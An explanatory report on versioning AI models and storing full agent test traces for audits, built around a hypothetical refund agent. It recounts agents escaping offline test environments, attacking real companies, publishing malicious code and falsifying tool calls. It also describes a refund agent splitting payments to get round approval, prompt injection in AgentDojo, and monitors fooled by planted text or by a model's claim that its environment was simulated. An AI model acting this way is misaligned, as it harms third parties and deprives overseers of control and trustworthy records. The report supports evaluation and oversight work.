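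GPT-4's coding score fell from 52% to 10% because the June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, which the automatic checker could not run. The fall became famous as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse, but with the marks removed, the June version's code was better than before. Narayanan and Kapoor's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) criticised the original version of the study for failing code over its formatting without checking whether it was correct. They also found that the study's mathematics test asked only about prime numbers. When they tried composite numbers, the March version called almost every number prime and the June version called almost every number composite, so neither was really testing for factors.

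Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%. However, many of their composites were easy to recognise, such as even numbers, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with small factors. The two results are therefore compatible. GPT-4's behaviour had clearly changed, but the size and even the direction of the change depended on what counted as success in the test.

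The safety results are less open to this criticism, because people labelled all the responses to the sensitive questions. GPT-4's improvement under the jailbreak is far too large to be chance, though the small rise for GPT-3.5 on plain questions could be. The study is often misdescribed in another way. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites the fall in working code as a change "without any version change", but Chen and colleagues compared two named snapshots. Their results are evidence of how much the model behind an alias can change, not that either snapshot changed.

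### Fixed snapshots and urgent patches

People who want fast updates can cite the same table. A company that stayed on the March snapshot of GPT-4 for reproducibility kept a model that answered 78% of harmful questions under a well-known jailbreak, when a version that answered 31% was available. If somebody publishes a sentence that makes the shop's model approve any refund, the shop will want a patched model that day.

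But an automatic update can also do harm. In April 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o in a way that made it excessively agreeable, and withdrew the change within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that the model's name stayed the same throughout, so users could not tell which version they had, and researchers who had tested the model a few days earlier could not tell whether their results still applied. OpenAI was clearly right to withdraw the change quickly, and giving each version its own identifier would not have slowed the withdrawal.

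A provider can patch a model quickly and still keep earlier tests reproducible, because the old version has to remain identifiable and available only to testers, not to customers. The provider can release the patched model under a new identifier, move the alias to it at once, and keep the old snapshot for auditors. If the patch is a new classifier outside the model, the provider can give it a version number and return that number with each response. Providers may reasonably worry that a detailed announcement would help attackers, but a version number and a date reveal almost nothing about the weakness being patched.

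Abraham and Bucknall propose that the duty depend on the kind of change. A large shift in capabilities or refusals would require a full new evaluation, a measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation, and any change to a system prompt, classifier, router or similar component would require a public log entry within a fixed period. They offer their thresholds only as illustrations and acknowledge that providers might keep behaviour stable on the reference tests while it drifts elsewhere.

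Until providers do this, companies have to manage updates themselves. Chishti and colleagues suggest that a company write down its requirements for the model, group its tests by type of risk, and adopt a new version only if every group meets its threshold. Their trial was small, with 25 prompts each run by hand three to five times. A function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next. They suggest a silent change may have caused this, but ordinary sampling could explain it equally well. Separate thresholds are still a good idea for the shop, because a drop in improper refunds could otherwise hide a rise in leaked addresses.

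Such a check can only block changes that the shop is free to decline, so the shop should use a fixed model snapshot in production. Before switching, it should run the 400 scenarios several times on both the old and the new version. If attackers are already exploiting a weakness, it can reasonably switch first and test the same day, as long as it records when it switched and doesn't report January's pass rate as the new system's.

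## Why re-running a test cannot replace a stored record

Suppose the shop kept everything it needs to run January's agent again, including a fixed snapshot of the model, but deleted the 400 traces to save space. In June, an auditor could run that agent as often as the budget allows and measure its pass rate more precisely than the shop did. But the auditor couldn't find out whether any of the original 400 runs emailed a real customer, because new runs are different events.

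The argument for keeping every run has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can recreate a particular run of an agent at will.
2. Many audit questions arise only after the run.
3. The pass rate does not determine their answers.
4. Therefore, nobody can later audit what the testers did not store.

### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. Anthropic then searched the records of its past tests for signs that Claude had reached the internet from environments meant to be offline. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), the company began the search on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents, in six of 141,006 stored runs.

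In these tests the model plays an attacker and has to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a fictional company's network. The prompts stated that there was no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the environments, there was. The traces showed the following:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four, its written reasoning eventually acknowledged that the system was real.
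- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.
- An unreleased research model broke into another company's application, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations. Neither had noticed the intrusion, and both learned of it because Anthropic had kept the traces.

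When the earliest of these runs took place in April, nobody asked whether the model had reached the internet, because both companies believed that it couldn't. Testers are unlikely to check for something they assume is impossible. Other problems are easier to foresee, and for those a live monitor is better than an archive. OpenAI (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days into a test, and contained the activity within about an hour.

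### What new runs can show

Anthropic would probably not have found its incidents by running the tests again. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns, and Anthropic reports that each incident run took between 10 and 34 hours of active work. A faithful re-run would also be dangerous, because the connection would have to be open and the model might attack real companies again. Closing the connection would make the re-run safe but would also prevent the incident it was meant to reproduce.

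A batch-invariant server is an exception to the first premise because it can recompute a run token for token under the original conditions. But those conditions include every tool response, and many of the responses in these runs came from live websites. To repeat a run exactly, a tester would need to have stored all of its tool responses, which would already make up most of a trace.

A stored run also allows a more useful kind of re-running, in which the model continues many times from a chosen point. The shop might try this after a rare leak, and Anthropic did it in a September 2026 follow-up with the research model that had stopped its attack. The model went on attacking in most of the new continuations, so the original stop may have been luck. Anthropic also restored the Mythos 5 run and inserted a reminder of which systems the exercise covered. The model stopped immediately in 90% of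 continuations when the reminder was the last thing in its input, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

New runs are often better evidence than old ones for questions about rates. Anthropic built a simulated version of the incident to compare its newer models with Mythos 5. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Older runs could not have supplied the newer models' figures. Anthropic is cautious about applying those figures to the real world, because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly writing that the environment was simulated.

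A pass rate does not show what happened in any one run. If 372 of 400 runs passed, some of the 372 may still contain an email to a stranger that the judge never checked for. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that agents with tools such as code execution and internet access can solve a test's tasks in many ways its designers did not intend, so a correct answer is weak evidence of how the agent got it.

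| Question about the refund agent | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|
| How often does January's agent split refunds? | New runs of the January agent |
| Does June's agent leak addresses more often than January's? | New runs of both agents |
| Did any of the January runs email a real customer? | The January traces |
| Which of the January passes depended on a faulty tool? | The January traces |
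| Would those scenarios have passed with the tool repaired? | The January traces to identify them, then new runs |

### Nine answers marked wrong and eleven problems re-run

Anthropic has used both methods to correct the same kind of error. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 originally reported a score of 74.72% on BrowseComp, which tests a model's ability to find obscure facts on the web. In March 2026, an improved program for detecting cheating flagged nine more answers that the model had reached by an unintended route. Anthropic marked these stored answers as wrong without running anything again, and the score fell to 74.01%.

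Anthropic also reports a score for a set-up in which several agents work together. The program flagged 11 problems in this set-up, and Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems. Five of the answers were still correct, and the score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. When Anthropic did the same for Claude Opus 4.6, 8 of 11 answers were still correct and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

Marking the nine answers as wrong gives the share of problems the model solved legitimately in the original test. Re-running estimates what it would have scored if the leaks had never existed. Marking answers as wrong is harsher, because a model that comes across a leaked answer might have solved the problem without it. If Sonnet had answered the flagged problems correctly at the rates seen in the two re-runs, it would have gotten about four to six of the nine right and scored 74.3% to 74.5%.

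Even the re-runs depended on stored evidence. Without it, Anthropic would not have known which 11 problems to run again and would have had to repeat the whole test. Ordinary variation between runs could easily hide an effect of less than one percentage point.

Anthropic's correction re-verified only the best-scoring single-agent configuration, so the other single-agent scores may still include such answers. The figures for Sonnet's multi-agent score are also slightly inconsistent. The score fell by 0.55 points, which corresponds to seven problems, but if 5 of the 11 answers stayed correct, the model can have lost at most six. The changelog doesn't explain the difference, and an outsider would need the labels for the individual problems to do so.

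### Two records of one intrusion

The Hugging Face intrusion is a harder test of the argument because two companies held separate evidence about it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The analysis produced a timeline, identified the credentials that the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face could then replace the affected credentials. Re-running its test would not have shown OpenAI which credentials its agents had taken in July.

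Hugging Face did not yet know which model was responsible. OpenAI had that information but did not realise that the intrusion was its own. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 16 July whether OpenAI itself had been affected. On 20 July it asked for help revoking some Hugging Face credentials that had come up in its investigation. OpenAI connected the two cases only after Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them. OpenAI later attributed much of the activity to an internal research model.

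Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face eventually recovered about 17,600 actions, most of which had failed. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the agent was trying to steal the solutions to its test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came to a different conclusion. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the review. They had access to about 1,300 of OpenAI's traces, which included the models' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an improvised message board.

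The reviewers found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to want mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal answers. METR's account of the motive is probably the better one, because the reviewers could read what the agents wrote to each other and in their own reasoning. Hugging Face's logs were better evidence of what the agents had done to its systems.

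Somebody else may have kept evidence, so it is a little too strong to conclude that nobody can audit what the testers did not store. But testers can't count on others to keep it. The organisations that Anthropic contacted had not noticed the intrusions, so they had no reason to preserve their logs.

OpenAI's evidence was incomplete too. METR estimates that the traces covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Most traces lacked a small part of the run, and none included the time of each action, so the reviewers had to reconstruct the times. In more than 7% of the traces, agents had deliberately falsified some tool calls to test whether they could. The cases the reviewers found were all small and obvious, but the reviewers could not rule out that agents had altered or deleted other evidence.

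A company that stores everything can still mislead an auditor, even unintentionally, by showing only a selection. For the reviewers' first two visits, OpenAI provided about 285 traces, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Before the third visit, it ran a simpler search for agents that had used the message board and provided 1,196 traces, some of which the reviewers already had.

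### The right to have past runs checked

Many companies buy safety tests from outside firms and never see the environment in which the tests run. A commentary in SC Media, a trade publication on computer security, asks what happens if the testing firm discovers three months later that it had set up the harness incorrectly. The buyer will want to know whether its own runs used the faulty configuration. The commentary proposes three contract terms:

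- **A record of each run.** It gives the date, the version of the environment, the network access that was actually in force and a few other details.
- **A duty to notify.** The testing firm tells every customer whose runs used a faulty configuration, even if the fault came to light in another customer's test.
- **A right to retrospective mapping.** After a serious fault, the customer can ask the firm to check all the customer's past runs against the faulty configuration and report the result.

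The Irregular case shows why a buyer might want these terms. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet from one of Irregular's environments, and Meta disclosed a similar incident. Irregular attributes all the disclosures to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario for each of its first three incidents. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* points out that Irregular never gave a total number of incidents. It quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, as saying that an outside reader could not falsify anything in the statement. A list of the affected runs, with the scenario and configuration of each, would show how many incidents there were and whether they had a single cause.

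Such a list would probably have helped Anthropic as well. In its July review, Anthropic relied on an AI agent to search for runs that might have had internet access, and the agent missed a set of them. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while assembling traces for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. If each run had come with a record of its network access, staff could have looked up the exposed runs instead of searching for them. That access would have had to be measured, because everyone had documented the environment as offline.

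Retrospective mapping identifies the runs that a fault could have affected, but finding out what happened in them requires the traces. Suppose the shop discovers in June that one version of its harness failed to reset the test database, so the refund tool rejected some improper refunds as duplicates and the judge passed the runs. The shop searches the traces of the January runs that used that version for rejected refund calls. If it finds nine such passes, the corrected result is 363 out of 400, or 90.75%, and the January agent exceeded the shop's 7% limit on failures. Without the traces, the shop could re-run the January agent on a repaired harness and would probably get a score lower than 93%, but it couldn't tell how much of the difference the fault caused.

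According to SC Media's commentary, the right is hard to honour once logs have expired or if nobody recorded which configuration each run used. A buyer therefore has to negotiate the right before the first test.

### Unasked questions and unread runs

One objection is that a search of stored records finds only what somebody thinks to look for, and Anthropic's experience partly supports this. After the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million traces. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million traces, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. But the first scan filtered out about 472 million traces, so the search would have missed a harmful run without those signs. Finding the known incidents again is only modest reassurance,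 because a search that catches half of all such incidents would still catch all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like.

An automated monitor can also miss an incident in a trace it reads. Anthropic tested some of its new monitors on the old traces, and those that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness failed to flag the Mythos 5 run. The model had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, and the monitors treated this claim as true.

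Stored runs allow people to correct mistaken explanations of a model's behaviour. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. For the September follow-up, researchers showed each tool response from the Mythos 5 run separately to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the responses to be from real systems, but the model's reasoning during the run had clearly identified only about 1% as real. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour partly to biased reasoning and writes that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs. Nobody could have tested those claims if Anthropic had kept only the July summary.

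People can also read a random sample of runs, which usually finds common problems but can easily miss rare ones. If 1% of runs contain something strange, a random sample of 1,000 will almost certainly include at least one of them. But 1,000 runs sampled at random from Anthropic's 141,006 would have had only a 4% chance of including any of the six incident runs.

Another objection is that most stored runs are never read, so the archive gives a false sense of security. Anthropic's incidents did go undiscovered for months, and the company concedes that it and Irregular could have reviewed the traces more thoroughly. Reading isn't always enough either. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June to agents using an improvised message board. Staff looked into it and decided the test did not need to stop, and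 the attack on Hugging Face began 12 days later.

AI can now search archives too large for any human team to read, but it cannot yet certify that they are free of problems. METR used about $400,000 worth of model access for its review and had to leave most of the reading to AI agents. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and nobody noticed for some time. Irregular says that logs of cybersecurity tests are full of attacks the model was supposed to carry out, so ordinary monitoring tools raise far too many alarms. It considers manual review necessary but insufficient.

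These are good reasons to read more of the archive and to have people check what the AI readers report, but they are weak grounds for storing less, because nobody knows in advance which runs will matter. A company might keep only a random tenth of its runs to save money and limit the private data it holds. If Anthropic had done so, it would have had a 53% chance of losing all six of the runs it found in July, and a 90% chance of losing the evidence of the Mythos 5 incident, which occurred in a single run.

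## What the record of an agent's run must contain

A company that keeps every trace may still be unable to answer an auditor's question, because a trace with thousands of entries can lack the one field needed to answer it. The easiest way to find out which fields are needed is to audit one run several times, each time with more of its record.

### One refund run with four amounts of evidence

Suppose in one of the January scenarios, a customer wants to return a coffee grinder they bought 45 days ago for $180. Since 1 January, the shop has accepted returns only within 30 days of purchase, down from 60, but nobody removed the old rule from the document store.

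1. The model searches for the refund rules, and the document store returns the old rule.
2. The model calls for a refund of $180. The policy check refers the call to an employee because single refunds over $100 need approval, and the harness reports this back to the model.
3. The model calls for a refund of $90, which the policy check permits.
4. The model calls for another $90 on the same order, and the policy check permits that too.
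5. The model writes to the customer that the $180 is on its way.

An auditor who has only the final message sees a polite and possibly correct reply. It doesn't even establish that any money moved.

If the record also includes the model's outputs, the auditor finds three refund calls that add up to $360. The customer may have received twice the price of the grinder. Or the first call may have timed out, or somebody may have refused it, and the agent then tried smaller amounts. The outputs fit all three explanations.

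The retrieved text makes the agent look better, since 45 days is well within the 60 that the passage allows. But the wording doesn't show that the passage had expired. If the shop also stored the document's version and effective dates, the auditor can tell that the shop owed this customer nothing and that the error began in the document store.

The policy decisions change the verdict again. The check applied version 3 of its rule, which limits only single refunds, so it referred the first refund for approval and permitted the other two. As a result, the agent refunded $180 without the approval required for the first refund. The check worked correctly under version 3, but under version 4, which adds up all refunds on an order, permitting the last refund would have been a fault. The shop therefore needs the version number to know whether to rewrite its rule or repair its program.

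The auditor still needs the complete input of the next model call to find out whether the harness passed on the reason for the referral or just an error code. An agent that received only an error code did not knowingly evade anything. Only a record of approvals can show whether an employee agreed to two payments of $90.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with two bank transfers from AgentDojo, a collection of tests in which attackers plant instructions in text that an agent reads. In both runs, the agent reads its inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. The final call alone is not enough to tell the runs apart. In the harmless run, the recipient's account number also appears in the past transactions, whereas in the other it appears only in an email that the attacker planted.

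### What to store for each event

| Event | What to store | What it settles in the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| Every event | Run, position in the run, time on the harness's clock, and who or what acted | Whether the referral came before the two smaller refunds |
| Model call | Model version requested and returned, complete input, settings, complete output | Whether the model received the reason for the referral |
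| Retrieval | Query, full passages, document version and dates of validity, and the call that asked for them | Whether the 60-day rule still applied |
| Tool call | Tool, arguments, full result or error, and the affected data before and after | Whether $180 or $360 left the shop |
| Policy decision | Proposed call, ruling, reason, and the rule with its version | Whether the check followed its rule |
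| Approval | Who approved what, for which order and amount, when, and how often the agent has used it | Whether an employee agreed to the refund |
| Configuration of the run | System prompt, tool descriptions, code version, scenario, starting database, and judge | Whether a later run starts from the same point |

*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends storing both the sampling settings the tester requested and those the harness sent. The two can differ, for instance if software in between drops a temperature setting.

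Recording which call retrieved each passage helps protect against forgery. Kekatos and colleagues built a monitor that accepted any payee listed in earlier account data. They planted a single line, formatted like a directory entry, in each of the 403 banking runs that the monitor had flagged. In 94% of these runs, the monitor then accepted the attacker's account as a known payee. When they changed the monitor to accept only values returned by the agent's own lookups, the planted line never worked, and the monitor still caught as many attacks as before. An attacker who controls the lookup tool could still deceive the monitor.

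The record should show how many times an agent has used each approval. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) points out that an agent that retries or resumes after a crash can act several times on a single approval. If an employee approves a $180 payment and the connection fails just after the agent makes it, a retry could send another $180, and both payments would appear approved.

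### Five dimensions of auditability

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) offers a general framework for deciding whether a record is good enough. It distinguishes auditing, which is reconstructing and judging what happened, from auditability, which is the property of a system that makes auditing possible. The goal is accountability, which means that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with its rules and who was responsible if it did not. An audit verdict has five parts, and each depends on a different dimension of auditability.

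| Dimension | The auditor must be able to establish | How the refund record could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened | It lists a refund call without the amount |
| Lifecycle coverage | The context, including retries, refusals and approvals | It omits the referral, so the two payments look routine |
| Policy checkability | Whether the action complied with a stated policy | It has no field for approvals |
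| Responsibility attribution | Which person or component was responsible | It does not identify who maintains the refund rules |
| Evidence integrity | Whether the record is trustworthy | Someone could edit it unnoticed, for want of signatures or similar protection |

For the first dimension, Nian and colleagues separate coverage from fidelity:

coverage = recorded actions / all actions relevant to the policies

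fidelity = average share of the necessary fields that survive for each recorded action

The refund run contains four tool calls: one search and three refunds. Suppose an auditor needs five fields for each call: the tool, its arguments, the result, the time and the policy decision. A log that contains only the tool name for each call has 100% coverage and 20% fidelity. A log that contains all five fields, but only for the two refunds that moved money, has 50% coverage and 100% fidelity. The second log is more misleading because it shows two small refunds that each passed the check and omits the third, which failed it.

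If a log contains no approval, either nobody approved the refund or nobody recorded the approval. Nian and colleagues leave this problem with lifecycle coverage open, but they suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase. The shop could log that the harness sent an employee an approval request at 10:02 and had received no answer when the run ended.

The framework is a useful checklist, but Nian and colleagues have not yet tested it by auditing a deployed system on all five dimensions. They also give no guidance on how much coverage or fidelity is enough.

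### How one missing field makes a policy undecidable

Some policies are simple enough for a program to check against recorded fields. Nian and colleagues call these policies structural, and their check has three possible results: comply, violate or undecidable. Their main formal claim is that a policy is undecidable if a field it requires is missing from every relevant entry in the record, however many events the record contains.

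Suppose the shop's written policy forbids paying more than $100 on one order without an employee's prior approval. The shop logs the order number, amount and time of every tool call, but it doesn't log approvals.

1. Imagine two versions of the refund run. In one, an employee reads the referral and agrees to two payments of $90. In the other, nobody answers.
2. The tool calls are the same, so both versions leave exactly the same log.
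3. An auditor who has only the log must therefore give both the same verdict.
4. The first version complies with the policy and the second violates it, so either verdict would be wrong for one of them.

Adding one field to the log format would help. Without that field, each run could have a twin of this kind, so logging another million runs would not help.

Nian and colleagues' own proof is shorter because they define a policy as decidable only if the record contains every required field. That definition is a little too strict. A run whose only refund is $40 complies with the policy whether or not anyone approved it, so the verdict doesn't depend on the missing field. The two-version argument applies only where the field could change the verdict, but those are the runs an auditor is likely to ask about.

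Real test records often lack approvals and timestamps. Kekatos and colleagues examined 6,899 AgentDojo runs and found no explicit approvals. A second collection had them in 6 of 483 runs and a third in 2 of 571, and none of the three contained timestamps. Rules such as "a transfer needs an earlier approval" flagged 70.1% of successful attacks in the AgentDojo runs, but also 29.3% of harmless runs (36 of 123). Because the data contained no approvals and the program treated "undecidable" as "violate", the rules simply flagged risky kinds of action.

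They also measured how each additional field affected monitoring of the banking runs. A monitor given only the type of action flagged 79.2% of successful attacks and 11 of 25 harmless runs. When it could also compare the recipient with earlier account data, it flagged 70.0% of the attacks and 6 of the 25 harmless runs. Twenty-five runs is a small sample, but across all the models in the collection, adding this comparison removed false alarms in 75 of 700 harmless runs and added none. They could not test policies that depend on approvals or elapsed time.

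Each AgentDojo run contains just one user message, at the start, so nobody has a chance to approve anything, and a new column in the log would not have been enough. In τ-bench, a customer-service test where a simulated customer replies several times, 52.5% of 1,980 runs contained clear permission before the agent changed any data. The shop's scenarios therefore need a simulated employee who can answer a referral, or the approval field will be empty in every run.

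### What recording costs and what recovery can replace

Nian and colleagues measured how much time recording adds with Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call, checks it against policies and writes a signed record. Over 1,000 calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and 23.1 milliseconds or less for 99% of calls. A model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. The four tool calls in the refund run would take about 33 milliseconds longer in total, too little for a customer to notice. Members of the same group developed Aegis, so an independent measurement would be useful, but the figure would have to be a hundred times too low before speed became a serious objection.

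They also tested a way to recover information after the logs have been lost or removed. Their method slightly shifts the probabilities of tokens while several agents write a text together, which leaves a statistical signal for each agent. An auditor with the right key can then estimate which agent wrote which part. With four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly. In a harder test that removed all agent identifiers, accuracy fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%, which is far too unreliable for assigning blame, though other methods reached at most 4.2%.

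The method also has to be set up before the text is generated, by someone who controls how the model samples tokens. A company that rents its model usually lacks that control. Even perfect attribution would only identify who wrote the text, so it could not recover an employee's unrecorded approval. Nian and colleagues accept that no later analysis can restore a field that left no trace.

### Changes that the harness makes

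A log of model calls and tool calls can omit what the harness does between them. Suppose a customer starts a conversation by asking a shop's agent not to refund a card they have cancelled. When the conversation grows long, the harness replaces the earlier messages with a summary that leaves out this request, and the agent refunds the cancelled card. In a log of tool calls, the agent appears to have ignored the customer, although the request was no longer in its input.

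Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which such summaries kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. Their own design records every transfer of information that the harness makes. There are eight kinds:

- bringing in an observation from outside
- assembling the model's input
- condensing earlier messages
- writing to long-term memory
- merging memories
- carrying out an action
- restoring an earlier state
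- delegating work to another agent

Each record identifies the input, the output, who acted and under which approval, and which checks the harness ran. It stores short identifiers and content hashes and points to the full text elsewhere. The average record takes up 524 bytes, so the records for a thousand transfers take up about half a megabyte. Writing a record takes between 12 and 82 microseconds. Aegis takes much longer, partly because it also scans the content of each call and sends it to another program.

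One study compared three kinds of record on 240 runs, half of which contained a deliberate fault such as a dropped constraint or a reused approval.

| Record | Faulty runs detected | False alarms | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard trace of the agent's steps | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| All eight kinds of transfer | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

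The fields that link each output to its inputs were the most valuable part of the record. Without them, the design identified the faulty step in only 48.3% of the faulty runs. The 98.3% is probably too optimistic for ordinary use, because Shah and Kathrotia inserted the kinds of fault that their records were designed to catch. Nobody has measured how often faults occur in deployed agents or how many fall outside the eight kinds.

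### Full traces and ledgers

Having a model read full traces is expensive. If the shop wants to check its old runs against a new policy, a model has to reread every trace, and it has to do so for each later policy too. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) tests a cheaper method. One model reads each trace once and writes a ledger, a short factual account of what the agent did, without being told any policy. A second model later checks the run against each new policy using only the ledger.

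The evaluation used 900 runs from three collections of agent tests and scored the readers by AUC, the probability that a reader gives a randomly chosen violation a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen compliant run, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5. In the collection with the longest runs, on policies that combine several facts, a small model scored 0.777 with ledgers and 0.706 with full traces. A model more than twice its size scored 0.713 with full traces. Most of the small model's gain from ledgers came from a single policy, which forbade emails to anyone the user had not mentioned.

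Ledgers also saved tokens. Checking eight policies on one run took 45,000 to 50,000 tokens with a ledger, including the tokens used to write it, compared with 240,000 when rereading the trace for each policy. The saving began with the second policy. It mostly disappears if all the policies are available at once, because a model can then check them in a single reading of the trace.

Ledgers do worse than full traces, however, when the evidence is in long outputs. On runs where the agent operated a computer, the small model scored 0.770 with ledgers and 0.896 with full traces, because the signs of sabotage were in file contents and command outputs that the ledgers left out. Ledgers were also worse for policies about the content of messages, and sometimes failed to record whether the user or the agent had acted.

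A summary of an agent's run can be true and still omit what matters. For the refund run, "The agent refunded $180 for the grinder" leaves out the split. In the study, one ledger likewise reduced ten purchases to a single line and lost the amount needed to apply a spending policy. Even the best ledgers kept the recipient, amount or file together with the action in only 71% of cases.

Nagarajan and colleagues therefore advise organisations to keep the full traces. The shop could use ledgers to decide which traces to read first, but it should not use them to clear a run. With thresholds that allowed at most 10% false alarms, the ledger reader caught 60% of the violations that combined several facts, and the larger model with full traces caught 45%. Nobody has tested ledgers on agents that try to hide evidence from the model that writes them.

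### The log format of Inspect

Inspect, the open-source testing framework of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), already stores most of the fields in the list above. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, each log file begins with the configuration, including the model, its settings, the software package versions, the rules for approving tool calls, and the exact version of the test code. It also records whether the code contained changes not saved to the version history, and any settings changed during the test.

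The record then lists the events of each run. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event* lists separate event types for model calls, tool calls and approvals, among others. In the refund run, the approval event for the first refund would contain the proposed call for $180, the policy check's name as the approver, the decision "escalate" and an explanation. The two later refunds would each have an approval event with the decision "approve".

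Inspect has no event type for retrieval. It would record the search as a tool call with the passage as its result, so the auditor would learn that the 60-day rule had expired only if the search tool returned the document's dates. Approval events also have no field for the rule's version. The shop could record both the dates and the version in Inspect's general-purpose events for extra data. Inspect also cuts the recorded output of commands in its test environment to 100 lines, which could remove the kind of evidence that the ledgers lost.

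Each model call's input repeats the whole conversation so far, so storing every input in full would save the same messages many times. If every call adds one message, a run with 20 calls would store 210 messages instead of 20. Inspect avoids this by storing repeated messages only once. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, this and better compression make the logs of typical agent tests about ten times smaller. By default, however, Inspect keeps the raw exchange with the provider only for errors and the first few calls to each model. A tester who wants to check later exactly what the provider received and returned has to switch on full logging before the test.

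Inspect also lets people correct a score after the test. It keeps the original score and the new one, along with who made the change and why. The shop would need this history after re-scoring January's runs.

### Stated reasons and actual causes

Many traces include the model's written reasoning. Suppose that before the first payment of $90, the refund agent's model writes that smaller payments arrive faster. The trace is good evidence that the model wrote this sentence, but weak evidence that speed was the reason for the split. Shah and Kathrotia have the harness write every record because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted.

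The shop can test the explanation by restoring the run to the point after the referral and changing what the model is told. In 100 continuations, the model receives the original message that the refund needs approval. In another 100, it reads that large payments are slow today. If it splits the refund in 60 of the first group and 5 of the second, avoiding approval explains the splitting much better than speed does. The experiment measures the model's tendency, so it can't prove what caused the split in the recorded run.

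The model's written reasoning is still worth storing. If the model writes that it will split the refund to avoid approval, that is a useful lead for an investigator. But the finding that the agent paid $180 without approval should be based on the calls and the policy decisions, which are the same whatever reason the model gives.

### Where replay stops working

An engineer with a complete record can replay the refund run to test a change in the code. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a tool that records every model call, tool call and routing decision, then runs some of them live while the others return their recorded results. This works only if each result depends solely on the recorded input. For example, a step that reads the current date would compute a different return deadline in June than it did in January.

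*Repair or Resample?* (2026) gives four conditions under which such a replay is reliable:

1. The task, starting state, code and configuration are the same.
2. The code around the model always does the same thing when it receives the same inputs.
3. The record contains every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run.
4. The replay returns a recorded result only if the new request matches the old one in both position and content.

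The model itself can be as random as it likes, because the replay uses its recorded responses.

Suppose the shop wants to know whether version 4 of its rule would have stopped the split. The replay sends the recorded calls to the new check, which refers the $180 refund, permits the first $90 refund and refers the second, because the total would exceed $100. These results are reliable, but the next recorded response is the message that $180 is on its way, which would be false under version 4. The model would have received a second referral instead. The original run had no second referral, so the record doesn't show how the model would have responded. It might have given up, told the customer to wait, or tried a refund of $10.

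The engineer can let the model continue live from there, but its new calls may have no recorded responses. *Replayable Financial Agents* warns that a fixed list of responses is insufficient if the agent makes different calls, and says that unmatched calls need an explicit rule. The harness could stop the run and mark it as diverged, or send the call to a test copy of the database in the right state. Returning the next response on the list would be worse than either, because the agent might make a call about a $10 refund and receive the confirmation for a $90 one.

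*The Replay Gap* (2026) repeated the recorded actions of agents in fresh environments up to a chosen point and then let a model continue. Only one of the 11,702 repeated actions returned a different status code from the original. When a model then continued, the runs diverged, even if it was the same model as in the original run. On a scale where 0 means the same sequence of actions and 1 means a completely different sequence, the average difference was between 0.09 and 0.72 for the same model and between 0.58 and 0.95 for a different model.

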